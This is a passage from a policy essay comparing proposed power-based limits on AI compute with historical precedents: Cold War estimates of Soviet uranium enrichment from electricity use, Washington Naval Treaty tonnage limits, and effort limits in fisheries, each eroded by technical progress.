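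Different controls would fail at different times. Koopmanschap and Barten call the threshold at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point". They expect the search for hidden data centers to reach this point first, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings and there are many more buildings to check. Monitoring inside declared sites becomes more expensive as the threshold falls, but it doesn't fail at any fixed size, since inspectors can watch each chip separately. Tracking new chips from the factory also keeps working at low thresholds, although secret chip factories could eventually become feasible.

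Under this scheme, if officials tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. A government that expected to lower its cap later would therefore do best to find and register existing chips while breaking the cap still requires a large building.

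## What technical progress did to earlier physical limits

Governments have used physical quantities before to estimate or limit things they could not measure directly. During the Cold War, American analysts used electricity to estimate how much bomb fuel the Soviet Union could make. Between the world wars, the main naval powers limited each other's battleships by weight, and many fisheries managers limit fishing by counting boats and days at sea. In all these cases, people found ways to get more from each kilowatt-hour, ton, boat or day, though at very different speeds.

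### Estimating Soviet bomb fuel from electricity

Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Bomb designers prefer about 93%, so the uranium has to be enriched, which means raising that share. The first large enrichment plants used gaseous diffusion, in which compressors push a uranium gas through porous barriers over and over. Each pass raises the share so little that a plant needs hundreds or thousands of compressors. By 1945, the wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit, according to a passage by the nuclear policy scholar R. Scott Kemp in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025).

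A diffusion plant's output is proportional to the power it uses, so the CIA tried to find out how much electricity reached Soviet atomic sites. Its economists estimated a region's total generation and subtracted ordinary use, much as BC Hydro later looked for stolen power. Charles Reeves, who had controlled the flow of electricity around Boston, traced the power lines instead. His colleague Lowenhaupt (1967) describes Reeves's method in *The Decryption of a Picture*.

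In August 1958, Reeves showed Lowenhaupt a photograph from a Soviet magazine of the control room for the Urals grid. A diagram of the region's power stations, lines and substations covered the wall, but censors had taped over the names and meters. Reeves recognised one station by the layout of its transmission lines, which a Soviet trade journal had published. He checked others by comparing the dots on the diagram with the number of generators British visitors had reported. A Soviet book gave the length of one line "to Sverdlovsk" as 102 miles. Reeves measured that distance on a map and found that the line ended at Verkh-Neyvinsk, the site of a diffusion plant.

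By April 1959, Reeves had combined about 100 Soviet publications with reports from former prisoners of war and photographs from balloons. He estimated the plant's power supply at 1,000 MW, give or take 15%. Three months later, photographs from a U-2 spy plane showed that his estimate was about 10% too high. Epoch AI's estimates for today's data centers are generally less precise, even though its researchers have far better pictures.

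The CIA could not determine from electricity use alone how much uranium the Soviet Union was enriching. Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* reports that by 1965, American analysts had reasonably accurate figures for the electricity going into the diffusion plants but were very uncertain about the plants' efficiency. To estimate efficiency, they would have needed to know what was happening inside the buildings.

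### A fiftyfold fall in electricity

Engineers were meanwhile developing a much more efficient method, the gas centrifuge. It spins uranium gas at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more, which pushes the heavier atoms towards the wall and leaves slightly more uranium-235 near the middle. Even early centrifuges could produce weapons-grade uranium in 30 to 40 stages, according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008).

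The separative work unit (SWU) measures how much sorting of the two kinds of uranium atom a task requires, whatever the method. Holdren (2026) calculates in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* that producing a kilogram of 93% enriched uranium from natural uranium takes 202 SWU. An implosion bomb, which squeezes its fuel to make it explode, needs about 25 kilograms, or 5,050 SWU.

The World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* gives 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU for diffusion and about 50 for modern centrifuges, a fiftyfold difference. Holdren's figure for centrifuges is 100 to 150, which makes the improvement 17- to 25-fold. The table shows what each figure implies for a plant that makes enough uranium for one bomb a year.

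| Method | Electricity per SWU | Electricity per bomb | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | 2,500 kWh | 12.6 million kWh | 1,440 kW |
| Centrifuges, World Nuclear Association | 50 kWh | 0.25 million kWh | 29 kW |
| Centrifuges, Holdren | 100–150 kWh | 0.5–0.76 million kWh | 58–86 kW |

The figure for diffusion is a share of a much larger plant's power use, since it would make little sense to build a diffusion plant for a single bomb a year. A centrifuge plant can be that small, and Kemp describes one that would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. On the lower estimate, it would use about as much power as the 16 H100s, with their cooling, that Parshall tried to find on the American grid.

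Enriching uranium by diffusion took so much electricity that medium-sized countries could not do it, according to La Radioactivité's *The first enrichment process, a large consumer of electricity*. France's diffusion plant at Tricastin needed the output of three or four nuclear reactors to run at full capacity. The centrifuge plant that replaced it can produce 7.5 million separative work units (SWU) a year. At 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU, that takes an average of only 43 MW.

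The Soviet Union made the switch without the United States noticing. In a 1964 estimate, American intelligence analysts took the size of the diffusion plants as a sign that the Soviet Union was unlikely to be enriching much uranium with centrifuges. By the end of that year, according to Bukharin, Soviet engineers had completed a full industrial centrifuge plant at Novouralsk, which the CIA called Verkh-Neyvinsk. A pilot plant had started there in 1957, the year before Reeves began work on the photograph.

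Better estimates of the power supply wouldn't have helped much. At 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU, the diffusion plant could use its roughly 900 MW to enrich enough uranium for about 600 bombs a year. Modern centrifuges could do the same work with 18 MW, far less than the 150 MW margin of error in Reeves's estimate.

### What nuclear inspectors look for now

Centrifuge plants are hard to find from outside. According to Wood and colleagues, they use about 160 watts per square metre, similar to a restaurant, while diffusion plants use 10,000. Infrared cameras can't pick them out, and the little gas they leak can't be detected more than a few kilometres away.

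Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) therefore concentrate on the uranium. At declared plants, they compare the operator's records of material going in and out with what they find on site. They also look for microscopic traces of uranium, and in Iran they found traces of highly enriched uranium that suggested some of the equipment had come from abroad. They knew where to look because outside sources had revealed the programme in August 2002, after more than 15 years of secrecy.

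This method depends on access. A leaked 2025 IAEA report put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% at 440 kilograms, before the American strikes that June. In May 2026, Holdren wrote that it was impossible to tell from public information how much was still easily accessible. Enriching that stock to 93% would take only 110 to 140 more SWU per bomb. At Holdren's figures for centrifuges, that would use 11,000 to 21,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, or what one or two American households use in a year.

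Work already done creates a similar problem for AI. A developer who starts from a published model can skip most of the training, which is why the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a lower cap on further training of existing models. Operators can also repurpose both technologies quickly. They can start turning reactor fuel into bomb fuel within days using the same centrifuges, and they can train models on chips in a data center declared for inference only.

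Centrifuges reduced the electricity needed per separative work unit (SWU) but not the number of SWU needed for a bomb, which depends on physics and the bomb's design. AI differs mainly in that better algorithms also reduce the number of operations needed, so a fixed power limit weakens both as chips become more efficient and as algorithms improve.

AI is easier to watch than a nuclear weapons program in one respect, because AI developers keep training larger models, while a government that wants a few bombs can stop when it has enough uranium. The most advanced AI work therefore stays conspicuous, even as developing older capabilities becomes easier to hide.

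### Battleships by the ton

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922 to prevent an arms race. Its main limits applied to capital ships, the largest warships with heavy guns. The treaty text (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922, in Foreign Relations of the United States) allowed the Americans and the British a total of 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 tons each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. With a few exceptions, the signatories could not start building capital ships for ten years.

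The treaty had a large immediate effect. Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* (2025) puts the capital ships due for scrapping, including unfinished ones, at over 1.6 million tons. The five navies could initially keep about 1.8 million tons of capital ships.

The negotiators expected owners to improve their old ships. The treaty allowed up to 3,000 extra tons per ship for protection against aircraft and submarines, but it banned most changes to the main guns and side armour. A limit on a data center's power does not restrict upgrades in this way unless it also covers the chips.

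Designers of new ships tried to get as much as possible from each ton. Britain was allowed two new battleships and built the *Nelson* and *Rodney*, each with all nine of its 16-inch guns in front of the bridge. This shortened the section that needed the thickest armour and saved weight. The older *Hood*, at 41,200 tons, had only eight 15-inch guns. But it was much faster, so the new ships' extra firepower came partly from giving up speed.

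Designers could also exploit the definition of a ton. "Standard displacement" included the crew, ammunition and food but not the fuel, so a ship could be given more fuel and a longer range without using more of its tonnage allowance. NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* gives a later definition, agreed in 1936, that also excluded drinking water, lubricating oil and ballast water. The same ship could therefore have a lower official displacement in 1936 than in 1922, much as a data center looks smaller if its owner counts only the computing equipment.

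Navies also put more effort into ships that the treaty restricted less. The treaty allowed cruisers of up to 10,000 tons with guns of up to 8 inches and didn't limit their number, and several navies soon built cruisers of exactly that size. It capped the total tonnage of aircraft carriers, but counted only ships above 10,000 tons as carriers. The 1930 London treaty partly closed this gap by limiting the guns on smaller carriers, as NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* shows.

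Guns were the wrong thing to limit on a carrier, however, because neither its guns nor its tonnage determined how far its aircraft could fly or how many bombs they could carry. The 1922 treaty did not limit aircraft range or bomb load. By 1941, when Japanese carriers attacked Pearl Harbor, aircraft were far more dangerous to battleships than they had been in 1922. A limit on the number of operations used to train an AI model has the same weakness, because it does not cover the gains from letting the model reason for longer.

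### How navies broke the tonnage limits

The treaty required governments to tell each other when they started a new capital ship or carrier, and to report its displacement, length, width and depth in the water. A floating ship displaces its own weight in water, so a rival's engineers could use the dimensions to roughly check the declared displacement. But the treaty gave nobody the right to inspect a ship, and a government could lie about the dimensions too.

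Italy's *Zara*-class cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by more than 10%. British officials got a chance to check in 1936, when one of the cruisers, the *Gorizia*, had to go to Gibraltar for repairs. Some Japanese cruisers also exceeded the limit.

These violations were serious but fairly small, and the treaty still restrained the largest ships for more than a decade. An overrun of 10 or 20% would matter little under an AI power cap, since engineers could increase computing power by more than that in a year just by installing better chips.

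The limits on battleships ended mainly because Japan no longer accepted them. Japan gave notice in December 1934, which ended the treaty two years later, and then legally built the *Yamato*, a battleship of over 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns. Technology had made the limits less meaningful, but inspections and a better definition of tonnage wouldn't have kept Japan in the treaty.

### Boats and days at sea

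Fisheries managers often limit effort, such as the number of boats and the days they may spend at sea, but boats get better at catching fish. *Effort creep in longline and purse seine CPUE* (Hoyle, 2024) summarises research on an Australian prawn fishery, where adding satellite navigation raised a boat's fishing power by 4%. With a plotter to display the boat's position, the gain was 7% in the first year and 12% by the third, as skippers learned to use it. Better radio communication may have doubled the fishing power of some Japanese tuna boats in the 1950s.

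Palomares and Pauly (2019) reviewed 51 estimates of this "technological creep" and found that most were between 2% and 4% a year. In a University of British Columbia announcement, Palomares said that at this pace, ten boats would have the fishing power of 20 a generation later. According to the announcement, managers who regulate days and hours at sea usually ignore the effect.

Other researchers have found similar rates. Eigaard and colleagues (2014) estimated an average of 3.2% a year in *Technological development in fisheries management*. *A database of mapped global fishing activity 1950–2017* gives 3.5% overall, with 1.4% for industrial fleets and 5% for small-scale ones.

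The estimates depend on the length of the study. Palomares and Pauly's fitted formula gives about 4.3% a year for a ten-year study but only 1.3% for a 100-year study. They suggest that researchers tend to publish short studies just after an important new device appears. Hoyle warns that long studies may have the opposite bias, because they miss improvements to existing boats and gains in knowledge. Measurements of AI progress that rely on two models released a month apart have a problem similar to that of short studies.

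Scherrer and Galbraith (2020), in *Regulation strength and technology creep play key roles in global long-term projections*, give the correction that managers need:

Allowed effort = target share of the fish ÷ share caught per unit of effort

If managers want boats to take 20% of the fish in a year, and one boat takes 0.01% in a day, they can allow about 2,000 boat-days. If better sonar doubles the daily catch to 0.02%, they have to cut the limit to 1,000. A regulator would make the same correction to a power cap as chips and algorithms improve.

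Regulators can also choose a unit that changes less. Hoyle notes that if regulators limit fishing days, a crew can catch more by setting its nets more often each day. Limiting how many times crews set their nets removes that option. Better nets would still catch more, just as better algorithms would still help developers under a cap on H100-equivalents.

### The speed of AI compared with fishing

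Fishing boats improving at 3% a year would take about 130 years to match the fiftyfold gain that centrifuges brought to enrichment. The effective compute from a megawatt would grow fiftyfold in less than three years at the historical rate used in the previous section, and in a little over eight years at the slower rate assumed under a treaty.

Fisheries managers can ignore creep for several years and still have a roughly sensible limit, but an AI regulator could not. However, a change this fast is much harder to overlook, so a regulator would be more likely to get the size of the correction wrong than to forget it.

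Fishing also makes fish scarcer, so each day at sea brings in less, an effect with no clear parallel in AI. Hoyle cites a finding that the world's fleets caught fewer tonnes per unit of engine power and time in 2012 than in 1950, despite their new equipment. In Scherrer and Galbraith's simulations, better technology under weak regulation kept profits up and catches temporarily stable while the number of fish continued to fall. Similarly, an official who watched only total megawatts could miss a change in AI while that total held steady.

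### Revising limits and inspecting the right thing

Fisheries show the benefit of regular measurement. Scherrer and Galbraith report that most assessed fish stocks are now recovering. Unassessed stocks, which provide about half the reported catch, are probably in much worse condition. Countries that assess their fish may also enforce their rules better, so the assessments probably don't explain the whole difference.

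Fishery managers can also limit the catch itself, so they don't have to adjust the limit as boats improve. Inspectors can weigh fish when a boat lands, although crews may still hide some or throw them overboard. The equivalent for AI would be a limit on capability, but tests of capability are far less reliable than weighing fish.

Another approach is to stop the technology from improving. Hoyle cites a study of Dutch herring fishing that found almost no innovation for more than 300 years because the law prevented it. This is the closest precedent for the draft treaty's ban on much algorithmic research, although an illegal net is much easier to spot than a new training method.

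The Washington treaty provided for a conference after eight years to consider technical developments. That was a reasonable interval for battleships, but AI's effective compute per megawatt would grow almost 100,000-fold in eight years at the historical rate. An AI cap would need a review at least every year, and a treaty that required every member's consent to each change could easily deadlock.

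Nuclear inspectors adapted by checking uranium as well as buildings. The closest AI equivalent to enriched uranium is probably the trained model, but unlike uranium, a copied file leaves no dust for inspectors to collect. Chips are more like centrifuges, since inspectors can count them.

Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly every country could now build basic centrifuges without foreign help, so governments should pay more attention to why states want nuclear weapons. Only nine countries have them, which suggests most have reasons not to build them. The nuclear example is less encouraging for AI, because many companies already want to build the most capable model they can.
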